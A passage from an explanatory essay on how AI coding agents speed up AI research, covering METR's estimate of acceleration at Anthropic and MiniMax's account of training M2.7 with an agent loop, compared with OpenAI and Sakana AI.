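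More code doesn't translate directly into faster research either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. That estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, disagree with it.

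Measuring how fast the models improve is more informative. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

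The result is still uncertain because METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of it. But METR is independent of Anthropic and saw data that isn't public, while all the figures for M2.7's contribution come from MiniMax.

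Anthropic proposes tracking three things: how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For M2.7, MiniMax said only roughly how much of the research AI did. It later added a figure for computing power with M4, but it hasn't published a measure of oversight for either model.

### What set M2.7 apart

MiniMax described its process in more detail than OpenAI did. It listed the steps of the 100-round loop, named some of the changes M2.7 found, and published the formulas behind its reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave several good examples of how its staff used Codex but didn't give a comparable description of a complete process. Sakana AI was more open than either company, since it released the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, but it was improving an experimental agent rather than training a large commercial model.

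A more practical difference is that MiniMax released M2.7's weights. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex only through its own products, and a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Anyone with enough computing power can download M2.7 and keep using the same version. A university group could run it in an open-source harness, let it revise the harness over 100 rounds, and compare the first and last versions on held-out tasks. Other groups could then repeat the experiment with the same model.

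Such an experiment would show what the released M2.7 can do, but not what happened at MiniMax, because the internal versions that did the work aren't public.

M2.7 also shows that this way of working wasn't limited to the richest American companies. The model came within a point of GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.8% on SWE-bench Pro but was about 20 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each company ran its own tests, so the conditions may have differed, but the gap on Terminal-Bench is large, and that benchmark tests skills a research agent needs to launch jobs and read logs. MiniMax may have given M2.7 a role similar to the one OpenAI gave Codex, though M2.7 was probably less capable of doing it well.
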